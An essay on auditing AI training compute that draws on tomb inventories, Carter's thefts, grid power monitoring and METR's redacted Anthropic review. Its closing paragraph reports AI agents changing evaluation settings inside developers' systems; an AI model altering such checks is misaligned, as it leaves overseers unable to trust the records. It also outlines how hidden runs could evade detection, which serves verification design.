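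The graphite recorded the reactor's history, although nobody had designed it to. A data centre will probably need a recorder that somebody installs on purpose, such as a meter or a sealed processor. That recorder can cover only what happens after it is installed, so auditors who want to know in 2028 what a site did in 2027 need it in place by the start of 2027.

### Sites that nobody declared

A meter outside one data centre cannot detect a training run in another. *Mechanisms to Verify* describes this as a serious problem, because developers are learning to spread training over many smaller sites. A site with 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips uses about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. The report considers this too little to reveal the site, so it proposes tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings.

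Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, is more optimistic about the search. He considers much smaller sites, down to 16 H100 chips, the largest cluster that one draft treaty would leave unregistered. With cooling, such a cluster uses about 26 kilowatts day and night, roughly as much as 20 American households. It would stand out in a home, but about 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States use that much on average. Most of those buildings use far less at night, however. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six had a load nearly as steady as a training cluster's.

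Utilities have already found hidden loads of this size. By the early 2010s, illegal cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. Parshall estimates that about 4,000 sites were operating at the peak, each using 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering parts of its network with the sum of its customers' meters, and looked for thieves where the two differed. It eventually cut the theft by more than 80 per cent. This is the tomb method with a reference inventory that the thieves could not alter, because the utility took the readings on its own lines.

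The growers were stealing electricity, however, whereas a hidden AI cluster could pay for its power. If it shared a meter with a much larger customer, such as a factory, the readings alone would not reveal it. Inspectors would then have to visit the sites that might house it. Parshall finds that in many scenarios this would take roughly as many visits as the American workplace-safety agency already makes, about 30,000 a year.

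Very large hidden sites would be easier to find. A developer would need about 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP at one location within two years. Only about fifty industrial sites in the United States use enough power to mask that load, and satellites can easily detect data centres above about 10 megawatts. If the developer used hundreds of small sites instead, each would be harder to spot, but the inspectors would need to find only one.

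Parshall leaves out sites that generate their own power and clusters hidden inside declared data centres. A government that wanted to hide a training run could afford a generator. The grid search and the chip register partly make up for each other's gaps, because a site with its own power still needs chips and smuggled chips usually run on grid power.

### Secrets and borders

Developers and governments have good reason to keep auditors out. *Mechanisms to Verify* compares the sensitivity of AI code in some possible futures to that of the location of nuclear weapons. Even a power meter, if it is sensitive enough, may reveal more than intended. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which outsiders worked out a model's design from a chip's physical emissions. A slow meter at the edge of the site should reveal less than a fast sensor on each chip, but it also gives the auditor less evidence.

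Baker and colleagues borrow a solution from the IAEA, whose inspectors read their instruments on site with the owner present. The owner could also take apart a random sample of the sensors to make sure they contain nothing else. For reruns, Baker and colleagues would use a trusted cluster like the one in Shavit's plan, where the auditor secures the machines and the developer controls what information leaves the building.

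The grid search raises a different privacy problem because it involves the electricity records of people who have nothing to do with AI. Parshall notes that American law protects the privacy of businesses less than that of households. He also argues that monitors on the utility's own lines could do much of the search without data from customers' meters.

National borders are harder to deal with. A regulator in Brussels cannot send inspectors into an American or Chinese data centre without permission, and a developer can rent chips in a country that has signed no agreement. Baker and colleagues suggest using export controls to keep advanced chips in countries that cooperate. That would help with new chips, if the few countries that make them agree.

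A country can also sign an agreement and then refuse inspectors access, as North Korea did in 1993. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement can treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. The IAEA's board did much the same that April, when it found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and referred the case to the United Nations Security Council, although it still did not know how much plutonium was missing.

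## Whether a list can expose the party that wrote it

The IAEA caught North Korea in a false declaration because its inspectors took their own samples. If they had compared the declaration only with the plant's operating records, they would have been comparing two documents from the same government. People who work on AI verification disagree about how much an auditor can learn from a developer's own records. Erben and colleagues expect that a developer that falsifies one record will struggle to make the others match it. Supporters of outside measurement worry that a developer that writes every record can leave a training run out of all of them. The answer depends on the kind of gap and on whether the auditor starts from the list or from the things it should cover.

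### From the list and from the shelf

An auditor can look for each thing named on the list, which reveals things that are listed but absent, such as the silver chain and three silver jugs that Carter knew only from a docket. The auditor can also check whether each thing present has an entry, which reveals unlisted things, provided that the auditor decides where to look without relying on the list or its author. Neither check can detect a thing if both it and its entry are gone.

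| | Thing still present | Thing gone |
|---|---|---|
| Entry on the list | No gap | Starting from the list reveals the gap |
| No entry on the list | Only an independent search of the contents reveals the gap | Neither search reveals it |

International Standard on Auditing 501 describes test counts of stock in which a financial auditor traces some items from the company's count records to the shelves and others from the shelves back to the records. A company that wants a bank loan may list stock it doesn't have, which the auditor will discover by looking for the listed items. A company that wants to pay less tax may leave stock off the records. Everything on its count sheets will then be on the shelves, so the auditor has to start from the shelves to find what was left out.

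A developer that wants to stay under a compute threshold has the same motive as the company dodging tax. An auditor who picks a declared run and asks for its saved copies and chip time can expose a run that the developer invented or inflated to explain busy chips. To find an undeclared run, the auditor has to pick a chip and an hour and ask which declared run the chip was working on. Shavit's inspectors would work this way, starting from snapshots of chip memory and a chip register kept by someone other than the developer.

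The contents of a data centre also disappear much faster than those of a tomb. Suppose a developer trains a model for three weeks, copies it to a disk, and deletes the log and everything else from the servers. A month later the chips are busy with other work, and an auditor will find no trace of the training, whether they start from the records or from the machines. The remaining evidence is in other people's records, such as the power company's readings.

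An auditor who has two lists can sometimes estimate how much is missing from both. Ecologists use this method to count fish. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch carries marks. If one list has *a* entries, another has *b*, and *m* entries appear on both, then:

estimated total = *a* × *b* ÷ *m*

Suppose a developer lists 50 training jobs, its cloud provider lists 40, and 36 jobs appear on both lists. The estimated total is 50 × 40 ÷ 36, or about 56. Together the lists contain 54 different jobs (50 + 40 − 36), so about two are probably missing from both. The formula works only if a job missing from one list is no more likely to be missing from the other. That may be roughly true of clerical mistakes, but not of deliberate concealment. If the developer also trained ten secret models on its own chips, neither list would include them and the estimate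 would still be 56.

### Ten royal tombs at Thebes

It is hard to test a list when its author may have had something to hide, as an Egyptian tomb inspection from about 1110 BC shows. The inspection took place some two centuries after the thefts from Tutankhamun's tomb. The Abbott Papyrus, now in the British Museum, covers four days in the sixteenth year of the pharaoh Ramesses IX. On the first day, a commission inspected ten royal tombs at Thebes and reported that thieves had broken into one, that of King Sobekemsaf II. It also found that thieves had disturbed two of the four tombs of a group of temple singers and all the tombs of ordinary citizens.

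Paweraa, the official in charge of the west bank of the Nile, had reason to want a short list of robbed royal tombs because he was responsible for their safety. On the second day, the inspectors went to the Valley of the Queens with a coppersmith named Peikharu, who had confessed two years earlier to stealing from the tomb of Queen Isis. He could not point out the tomb, even after a brutal beating, and the inspectors reported that nobody had disturbed the tombs there. Paweraa's rival Paser, the mayor of the east bank, thought the celebration that followed was aimed at him and said he would take five charges to the pharaoh. Two days later, a court heard the matter and discredited Paser.

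The Egyptologist T. Eric Peet thought the papyrus gives Paweraa's side of the story. He also suspected the report from the Valley of the Queens, because officials found the tomb of Queen Isis violated about a year later. Peikharu's old confession to robbing the tomb adds to the suspicion, but it is weak evidence because he couldn't find the tomb, and thieves could have broken in during the year between the report and the discovery.

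Papyrus Leopold II contains the confession of the thieves who robbed Sobekemsaf's tomb. It supports the one royal loss that the inspectors reported, but it cannot be used to check their verdict on the other nine tombs. It also may not be independent evidence, since it could have come from the same office as the Abbott Papyrus. Jean Capart, Alan Gardiner and B. van de Walle, who considered the Abbott Papyrus trustworthy, found that the two papyri have the same height, length and script.

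The later trials took place under Ramesses XI, about a quarter of a century after the inspection. The back of the Abbott Papyrus has two lists of thieves, and some of their cases came up in these trials. The trials leave no doubt that thieves were busy in the cemeteries of Thebes, but they don't prove that Paweraa's side had lied, because a theft that came to light then could have happened after the inspection.

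Someone outside Paweraa's control would have had to enter the same tombs that week to test the inspectors' report properly. Even that check could have missed a robbery, because the tally covers only the royal tombs the commission visited. If thieves had robbed an eleventh tomb, the papyrus could omit it and still be correct in every line.

### Carter's missing collar

Carter's records have been much more damaging to him. In *An 18th Dynasty gold necklace for sale*, the Egyptologist Marc Gabolde traces a broad collar from the chest of Tutankhamun's mummy, number 256ttt in Carter's catalogue. Carter described it in his journal on 15 November 1925. Two of his cards, now at the Griffith Institute in Oxford, record its position, materials and design and include a sketch. Carter removed part of the collar, including the gold clasps, but left most of it on the mummy under a layer of wax. Harry Burton,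 the expedition's photographer, photographed the part left on the mummy on 21 October 1926.

The Egyptian Museum in Cairo has no number for the collar. A modern catalogue mistakenly gave it the number of a knot-shaped gold amulet. In 1967 the Nelson-Atkins Museum in Kansas City bought two gold falcon heads from Spink & Son, a London dealer. Each has delicate hinges that once joined it to another piece. Carter's cards describe "flexible gold hawk-headed clasps", and Gabolde knows of no other Egyptian collar with hinged clasps.

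Spink's letter to the museum said that a member of Carter's family had given the falcon heads to a surgeon who attended Carter, and that Spink had bought them after the surgeon's death. Its invoice also said they originally came from the family. Gabolde thinks the letter is partly wrong. His best candidate for the surgeon, Lord Moynihan, died in 1936, three years before Carter, so he more likely got them from Carter himself. The letter also says that some other beads came from the same necklace, but they do not fit Carter's description of the collar. The match between the hinges and the cards is better evidence than the dealer's paperwork.

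The beadwork that Carter left on the mummy has vanished too. In 1968 a team X-raying the body found that thieves had cut through the ribs and removed the front of the chest, apparently to take the beadwork in one piece. Nobody knows who they were or when they came. Carter's cards and Burton's photographs establish this loss as firmly as the other, but in this case no pieces have surfaced to suggest who was responsible.

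Gabolde looked for other objects that have a number in Carter's catalogue but no number in Cairo. The quality of the match depends heavily on how much Carter and Burton recorded.

| Object | What they recorded | What surfaced | How well it matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collar 256ttt | Journal entry, two cards, sketch, photographs of the part left behind | Two gold falcon heads in Kansas City | Very well, because of the hinges |
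| Headdress 547a | Description, and a photograph showing at least 143 vase-shaped beads | Necklace in St Louis with 105 vase-shaped beads | Same unusual shapes, but some colours and numbers differ |
| Beads 256y | Short description without a number or measurements; no photograph | String of 44 gold and 43 blue glass beads in the British Museum | Same materials, but there is nothing to count or measure against |
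| Collar 256bb | Descriptions and a sketch of the beadwork | Faience collar in Brooklyn | Similar beads, but the sketch suggests seven rows and the collar has room for six |

The differences do not rule out a match, because later owners restrung beads to suit themselves. A necklace that failed to sell at Christie's in 2015 prompted Gabolde's study. It has drop-shaped gold beads in isolated pairs, an arrangement he has never seen in ancient work. He thinks its beads came from collar 256ttt.

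After Carter died, he could no longer control who examined his collection. Spink valued it for probate, in effect starting from the objects he held, and its list describes a "small lapis-lazuli Sphinx" that Egyptologists have since matched to number 44hh in Carter's catalogue. Carter's niece sent some pieces to Egypt, where they entered the national collections in 1946, and the Metropolitan Museum returned nineteen more in 2010 and 2011. Gabolde allows that Carter may have taken some beadwork home to restring it and then found himself stuck with embarrassing "loans", but the records cannot establish what he intended.

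One object came to light while Carter was alive. He had given an amulet to Gardiner, who had helped him with the tomb's inscriptions, and assured him that it did not come from the tomb. Gardiner showed it to Rex Engelbach of the Egyptian Museum, who saw that it matched examples from the tomb made in the same mould and told him it was undoubtedly stolen. In 1934 Gardiner wrote to Carter, complaining of the awkward position this had put him in. Bob Brier published the letter in *Tutankhamun and the Tomb That Changed the World* (2022). Engelbach recognised the amulet without needing Carter's list, but he saw it only because Gardiner showed it to him.

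Gabolde can find only objects that Carter recorded. If Carter pocketed a ring before giving it a number, there would be no card, no photograph and no missing number in Cairo. Gabolde's list of missing pieces is therefore a minimum, and nobody can use it to estimate how much Carter took in total.

### Four questions about a training log

Carter's records could expose him for four reasons, and an auditor can ask whether each one applies to a developer's records.

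Carter described the collar while it was still on the mummy, possibly before he had thought of keeping any of it. An auditor should ask whether the developer wrote each log entry, and lost the ability to alter it, before having a reason to hide the run. A hash chain with codes lodged every hour with an outside party lets the auditor check this for logged runs, but not for runs that the developer kept off the log from the start.

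The evidence also existed in several forms. To erase the collar from the record, Carter would have had to rewrite his journal, replace two cards and destroy photographs. So an auditor should ask how many copies of a log exist and whether any one person can change them all.

Burton, not Carter, took the photographs. Carter trusted him enough to make him an executor of his will, but Burton's pictures of the beadwork on the mummy meant that the collar's existence did not rest on Carter's word alone. For a training run, the auditor should ask which records came from outside the company and what their authors would lose by contradicting the company. A cloud provider that earns much of its income from one developer may be about as independent of that developer as Burton was of Carter.

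Finally, the museum kept a separate register. Modern scholars could match its numbers with Carter's, and their list skips from 256x to 256z, so the missing beads are obvious. An auditor needs an outside register that can be matched with the developer's at the same level of detail. A cloud bill for 2 million chip-hours in March can support a total, but it cannot show that run 17 is missing. A bill that numbers each job might show this, if the developer must quote those numbers in its declaration.

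Even though Carter's case met all four conditions, the falcon heads took more than forty years to reach a museum, and Gabolde made his match about fifty years after that. An auditor who has to decide this year whether a model falls under the AI Act cannot wait decades for missing records to be found in someone's estate.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

An AI developer can let an outside organisation read its private records and still control what everyone else can check. In 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards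 Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of the internal data it saw, which includes training compute, measurements from several stages of training and the test scores of unreleased models.

METR was measuring the pace of research. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. METR was not looking for hidden training runs, and nobody has suggested that Anthropic hid one, but the records it saw are close to those an auditor of training compute would want.

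Much of the basis for that conclusion is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. The company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", saying that it wanted to keep confidential information from other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

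A reader can learn from that table, as from a docket on an emptied box, that the missing evidence existed and roughly what it concerned. Without METR's right to disclose redactions, Anthropic could have removed both the evidence and all mention of it. But the table covers only what METR saw. A file that a developer kept from its evaluator would appear in neither the published evidence nor the list of redactions.

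Outsiders can do part of the calculation themselves because the scores of public models are available. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looks only at those models can argue that progress jumped once, with the model Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. He thinks the scores of unreleased models rule that out, but those scores come from Anthropic, so a sceptic needs the company's help to recheck the argument.

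METR's access exposed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report. The public version, released in August, described AI as speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

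The numbers in the two versions barely differed, and the uncertainty around them was far larger than the gap between 1.97 and 2. The public version mainly left out the company's doubt about which side of the threshold it was on. METR could see this because it had both versions, while a reader with only the published report had nothing to compare it with. Gabolde was in much the same position as METR, since he could compare Carter's cards with the museum's numbers.

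In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". This could matter more than the number of documents the company hands over. An evaluator who reads only what the company selects starts from the company's list, while an employee can open a folder nobody has mentioned or ask a colleague what a group of chips was used for last weekend. How far METR can do so depends on the permissions Anthropic gives it. After a review of an Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR cautioned that its own practices would not withstand a developer that tried to game the process.

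Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing is premature because AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Training compute should be easier to audit, since a company can declare a number and a list of runs. But an auditor can't find an omission until the company makes that declaration, and Anthropic's October announcement gives compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material it cannot share publicly.

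A committee of the British House of Commons has tried to get the full METR report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused in a letter on 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair replied that day in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026). He argued that a reason for keeping information from competitors does not justify keeping it from Parliament, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. The committee could use that copy to check whether the redacted evidence supports METR's conclusions, but it would need records from someone else to find out whether Anthropic had shown METR everything relevant.

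## When a gap does not mean theft

Scholars could trace the gold falcon heads of collar 256ttt to Carter because he had described the collar carefully before it disappeared. Few lists are that careful. If lists made honestly often fail to match the things they describe, an auditor who finds a gap in a training log learns little from it, and may accuse a developer of hiding something that a faulty chip destroyed.

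Ancient Chinese tombs allow a fairer test of whether burial lists were honest than Egyptian ones do. Mourners often put a written inventory in the grave, and some graves lay undisturbed until archaeologists opened them. In those graves, robbery cannot explain a mismatch between the inventory and the contents.

### Inventories in undisturbed tombs

Mawangdui, in the southern city of Changsha, is the burial place of a Chinese marquis and his family. Tomb 3, which probably belonged to his son, dates from 168 BC. One wooden board from its inventory has a note in a second person's handwriting. According to Friedrich, in *The ‘Announcement to the World Below’ of Ma-wang-tui 馬王堆 3*, the note marks fifteen items as not issued. The scholar Chen Songchang thinks the writer added it while comparing the goods on display with the list. The *Yili*, an early handbook of ritual, describes such a check before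 the burial, with a scribe reading the list of gifts aloud while a tallyman checks them.

A tablet from the same tomb may contain the order for the check. Chen reads it as an instruction to compare the goods with the lists and report to the lord in charge of the burial. Other scholars have read it as a letter to an official of the underworld. Friedrich agrees with Chen because the tablet's wording has almost nothing in common with the known letters to the underworld.

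Without the note, archaeologists would have had fifteen entries with no matching objects. If robbers had broken in later, archaeologists would probably have blamed them for taking fifteen objects that never reached the tomb.

Inventories can also mistakenly omit objects that were buried. *Mawangdui, Excavated Materials, and Transmitted Texts* (1988) points out that tomb 3 contained a painted silk banner that its inventory apparently omits. In tomb 1, where the marquis's wife lay, scribes labelled some lacquer vessels with capacities that were wrong by as much as 50 per cent. Yan Liu (2015), in *Archaeological Manifestations of Rank and Status*, counts inventories in 21 tombs of the middle Yangzi region and notes that the quantities they list sometimes differ from what the mourners buried.

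Some lists match the goods in the tomb. Friedrich reports that in tomb 8 at Kongjiapo, the model slaves, carriage canopy and horses agree exactly with the numbers in a document buried with them. At Baoshan, in a tomb of 316 BC, the mourners divided the inventory into four parts and put one in each chamber. Archaeologists found the listed goods, but not always in the same chamber as the part that listed them. Someone who checked each chamber only against its own list would have reported some goods missing when they were in another chamber.

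These cases do not give an error rate, but they show that honest mourners left things out of the grave, left things off the list, and put things in the wrong room. An auditor should expect honest engineers to make similar mistakes in training logs and compute records.

A list may also have served a different purpose from the one archaeologists assume. The tomb of Marquis Yi of Zeng, who died in 433 BC, contained bamboo strips that many scholars have called an inventory. Habberstad (*Texts, Performance, and Spectacle*, 2014) argues that they record the chariots in his funeral procession. The strips give a total of 43 chariots, and small ink marks beside the names suggest that a scribe ticked off the chariots as they passed. The strips mention none of the tomb's bronze vessels or musical instruments, so comparing them with the whole tomb would produce a large false surplus.

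Two scholars who treated the strips as an inventory had to explain why the strips list nine spears of a certain type when the tomb held fourteen. They decided that five banners listed without spears must each have had one of that type, which made the numbers agree. Habberstad rejects this because other strips mention banners on a different kind of spear. An auditor can make the same mistake by accepting whatever explanation closes a gap.

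Even signs of editing need not be suspicious. Suzuki's (鈴木) *衣物疏からみた前漢末から魏晋にかけての納棺儀礼とその展開*, a study of lists of grave clothes, finds that many of the lists were added to, revised and recopied. The changes were meant to make the lists accurate, because someone would read them aloud while the clothes and gifts were displayed to relatives and other mourners. Customs also changed. Tian's (田, 2024) *西汉随葬品标识的初步研究* finds that labels on sealed containers match the inventories in tombs of the early and middle Western Han, a dynasty that ruled from 206 BC. In later tombs the labels and lists no longer overlap, so an archaeologist who expected them to match would find a gap in every late tomb.

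### Three thousand objects or twenty-seven thousand

Archaeologists' counts can differ more than the ancient ones. Early reports on Mawangdui listed just over 3,000 objects from its three tombs. In 2024 the Hunan Museum finished a new inventory of 26,937 items, according to the People's Government of Hunan Province's *Complete Inventory of Mawangdui Tombs Artifacts Finalized, Totals 26,937 Items* (2024).

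| Category | Items in the 2024 inventory |
|---|---|
| Intact textiles | 212 |
| Textile fragments | 24,278 |
| Lacquerware | 1,017 |
| Bamboo and silk manuscripts | 1,430 |
| Total | 26,937 |

Fragments of cloth make up 90 per cent of the new total. Without them the total is 2,659, less than the old figure. The three kinds of object account for the whole total, so the 268 wooden figurines that Yan Liu reports from the site must have been either counted as one of those kinds or left out.

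The recorders' circumstances also affected the records. When the first report came out in 1973, archaeologists were still excavating tombs 2 and 3, and the museum says a second report in 2004 still had significant gaps. Someone who compared the two totals without knowing this might conclude that thousands of objects had appeared without explanation.

Compute records have the same problem with units. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) explains that when a fault interrupted the training of the Salamandra language models, engineers had to submit a new job by hand. So a developer may declare one training run where its chip-scheduling system lists forty jobs. An auditor has to join those jobs before looking for a missing one, much as Carter had to reassemble a corslet whose pieces officials had scattered among Tutankhamun's boxes.

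### Faults, restarts and abandoned runs

Large training runs often break down. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware trouble almost every week with only 480 chips, and the failure of one chip forced the whole job to restart. Meta's Llama 3 run, on 16,384 chips, had 419 interruptions in 54 days, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026).

*MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate for 100,000 chips that assumes each chip's network link lasts five years on average. Five years is about 43,800 hours, so one of the links fails every 26 minutes on average, close to the usual figure of half an hour. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day, based on Meta's own production data.

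*Nemotron-H* (2025) notes that restarting from the last saved copy of the model discards every update made since. The chips used time and electricity to compute those updates, but the finished model contains no trace of them. If Meta had saved a copy every ten minutes, each of the 419 interruptions would have erased about five minutes of work on average, or some 570,000 chip-hours in all. The training log would show some steps twice, unless an engineer had removed the discarded ones.

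Salpekar and colleagues found that a conventional restart with 100,000 chips takes up to 10 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, the chips spend only 44 per cent of their time training. Over 90 days they provide 216 million chip-hours, of which restarts would use up 120 million. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs only about 7 million chip-hours on the first section's invented chip. An auditor who counted the chips but did not meter their activity could not tell whether they spent the missing hours waiting or training a hidden model.

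Meta's engineers have reduced this loss with a new method that restarts only the affected group of chips while the rest continue, which raises the useful share to 80 per cent. But with this method, the amount of data in each step varies with how many groups are running. An auditor can no longer multiply the number of steps by a fixed amount of data to get the total, and a step with less data than usual may only mean that some chips were restarting.

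Spare equipment adds to the unexplained total. The K2 team kept four extra servers out of the run, ready to replace any that failed. These servers, with eight chips each, held about 6 per cent of the team's chips, and the log of a week without failures would show no work on them.

Some faults change the training itself. A defective chip may return a wrong number without any error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta blamed it for six interruptions in the 54-day Llama run, and that Google estimated one case every week or two while training its Gemini models. If an auditor reran a stretch of training that contained such an error, the results would not match the log, just as if the developer had forged it. Salpekar and colleagues describe a case in which 32 neighbouring parameters, out of 2 trillion, jumped by more than ten million, and engineers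 eventually traced the jump to a single faulty server.

A system also does not always record that something has gone wrong. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites figures from ByteRobust, a system for keeping training going through faults. In three months on 9,600 chips, it detected 38,236 failures that produced an explicit error signal and 5,948, about 13 per cent of the total, that did not. It had to infer the latter from signs such as a sudden jump in the loss.

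Even without faults, most of the computing that goes into a model may lie outside the final run. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) accounts for all the compute behind Moshi, a speech model. For each part of the model and phase of training, the final run took between 0.9 and 15.5 per cent of the compute used in research and development. Failed runs took about a tenth of the development compute, as did experiments testing the effect of changing one component. On these figures, an honest developer that declared only final runs would leave at least five-sixths of its compute unexplained.

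Many of those other runs are very short. In the Moshi project, 42 per cent of runs used less than one chip-day of compute. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by trial and error, advises engineers to stop a run at step 30 if it shows a known sign of failure, instead of waiting until step 500. A developer that follows this advice will have many very short logs. An auditor should take them as a sign that the developer was avoiding wasted compute, unless something else is wrong.

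### How much a gap proves

The value of a gap as evidence depends on how often honestly kept records have gaps. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much this matters. The figures below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for training logs.

Suppose that before looking at a record, an auditor puts the chance of tampering at 5 per cent. Suppose also that 90 per cent of tampered records have a gap, and so do 30 per cent of honest ones. Then:

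chance of tampering, given a gap = (0.05 × 0.90) ÷ (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.30) = 0.045 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 14 per cent

In a set of 1,000 records, for example, 50 involve tampering, and 45 of those have gaps. The other 950 do not involve tampering, but 285 of them also have gaps. So only 45 of the 330 records with gaps involve tampering, and an auditor who accused all 330 developers would be wrong in about six cases out of seven.

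If only 2 per cent of honest records had gaps, there would be 19 false alarms instead of 285. The chance that a gap meant tampering would then be 45 ÷ 64, or 70 per cent. That is five times as high as before, even though the auditor would catch no more tampering.

| Tampered records with a gap | Honest records with a gap | Chance of tampering if there is a gap | Chance of tampering if there is none |
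|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 14% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 2% | 70% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 30% | 5% | 5% |
| 30% | 2% | 44% | 4% |

The lower half of the table may be closer to the truth for undeclared runs, because a developer that leaves a run out of every record creates no gap between them. In the third row, a gap is as common in honest records as in tampered ones, so finding one doesn't change the auditor's estimate of the chance of tampering. In the last column, the first two rows make a record without a gap look reassuring, but only because the calculation assumes that nine in ten cheats leave a gap.

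Several gaps are stronger evidence of tampering than one if they arose independently. Under the first row's assumptions, two independent gaps would raise the chance of tampering to 32 per cent. But a single failed disk can wipe a week of logs from many jobs at once, and an auditor who counted each job's gap as separate evidence would soon be certain of tampering that had not happened.

The note at Mawangdui suggests a way to reduce unexplained gaps in honest records. The fifteen items were missing, but a second person had written down why before anyone closed the tomb. If engineers recorded the reason for each restart when it happened and filed that entry with an outsider, the auditor could set aside the explained gaps and look at the rest. The two sides could also agree to ignore very small runs. Leaving out those under one chip-day would have removed 42 per cent of Moshi's runs from the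 audit and almost none of its compute. A cheat can write false reasons too, so recording reasons would also reduce the share of tampered records that show an unexplained gap. It still helps as long as the share of honest records with such a gap falls faster.

### Officials who emptied the royal tombs

Once an auditor is satisfied that something is missing, they still have to work out who is responsible. Reeves attributes much of the loss from the royal tombs in the Valley of the Kings to the ancient Egyptian government, though archaeologists long blamed robbers for nearly all of it.

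The tomb robberies at Thebes under Ramesses XI may have persuaded the king to give up his plan to be buried in the valley. Reeves argues that officials then began to dismantle the royal burials. They gathered the mummies into a few easily guarded hiding places and took the valuables for a state that had lost its foreign tribute and its gold mines in Sudan.

The officials documented part of this themselves in dated ink notes on coffins and wrappings. Reeves used these notes to trace what happened to individual kings' burials over more than a century. The inspectors of the Abbott Papyrus had found the tomb of Amenhotep I intact. Notes on his coffin record that officials restored his burial in the sixth year of King Smendes and again in the sixteenth. By the tenth year of King Siamun, his mummy was in the tomb of Queen Inhapi. Some forty or more years later, officials moved it to the family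 vault of a high priest, where archaeologists found it.

These notes mention restoration and reburial but not the removal of treasure. Reeves's evidence for the removal comes partly from a letter in which a commander called Piankh orders men to "uncover a tomb amongst the foremost tombs" and keep its seal until he returns. Reeves thinks Piankh was probably using the buried wealth to pay for a war in the south. The mummies support this, because whoever rewrapped and labelled them had first stripped them of their valuables, often roughly. The high priest Pinudjem I had his coffins adapted from a set made for King Thutmose I.

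Reeves also compares what is missing from different tombs. Ordinary thieves took things they could sell without awkward questions, such as linen, fresh perfumes, and metal they could melt down, and left a great deal behind. The tomb of the courtiers Yuya and Tjuyu was still full of furniture when archaeologists opened it, although Reeves thinks people had disturbed it three times. He attributes the much more thorough plundering of the tombs of Amenhotep II, Thutmose IV, Amenhotep III and Horemheb to an organised operation.

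A thoroughly emptied tomb is weaker evidence than the letter. It shows that the people who emptied it had time and labour, which a corrupt official could also command. Some tombs probably lost objects to both thieves and officials. Thieves entered the tomb of Thutmose IV early on, and officials repaired the damage under Horemheb. Other officials dismantled the burial generations later, and nobody can now tell which of the missing objects were stolen and which were officially removed.

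The officials' notes are a reason not to trust a record just because it is official. As far as Reeves can tell, they are accurate about dates and movements, and he could not have reconstructed the mummies' journeys without them, but they leave out the profit. Similarly, an auditor who finds that a developer deleted old training logs may also find a properly approved order to save storage space. That order may be genuine without being the whole reason for the deletion.

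### Telling a fault from a cover-up

An auditor can learn from what is missing, as Reeves did. A broken server loses whatever it was recording, whether or not anyone would want to hide it. A fault is therefore a poor explanation if the missing entries all come from the weeks in which a run passed 10^25 FLOP and the same servers logged properly before and after. To avoid this suspicion, a careful cheat would delete a broad stretch of the log and blame a crash, since crashes are common enough that one more would hardly attract attention.

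If a developer says a crash caused the gap, the auditor can check that claim against the rest of the cluster. In conventional training, one failed chip stops all the others, so a real crash should appear as a pause in every server's log and a drop in the site's power use. If the developer reports a two-hour crash but the electricity supplier's readings stay level, the chips were probably still running something. This check works less well with Meta's new method, because most of the cluster keeps training while the failed part recovers.

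Counting crashes is less helpful, because nobody knows the normal number precisely enough. On a cluster of about 32,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues recorded 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. With eight chips to a server, the same rate at 100,000 chips would mean a failure every 50 minutes, but their figure for that size is 18 minutes. An auditor who scaled up from the smaller cluster would find almost three times as many crashes as expected and might suspect an honest operator of inventing them.

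Engineers with full access can usually find the cause of an interruption. Of the 678 interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues classified on the smaller cluster, only seven remained unexplained. They also tested their diagnostic software by deliberately causing about 1,500 failures, and it identified the right server in 97.8 per cent of cases. But the software relies on detailed readings that each server keeps in memory only temporarily. Unless somebody saved those readings, an auditor who arrives six months later will have the engineers' conclusion and perhaps no way to check it.

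Tracing a change to a machine or account does not always identify a culprit. AI agents working inside developers' systems have changed evaluation settings, so a developer may be as surprised as the auditor to find its records changed. The auditor then needs to know which account made the change, what instructions the agent had, and whether the company reported the problem when it found out.

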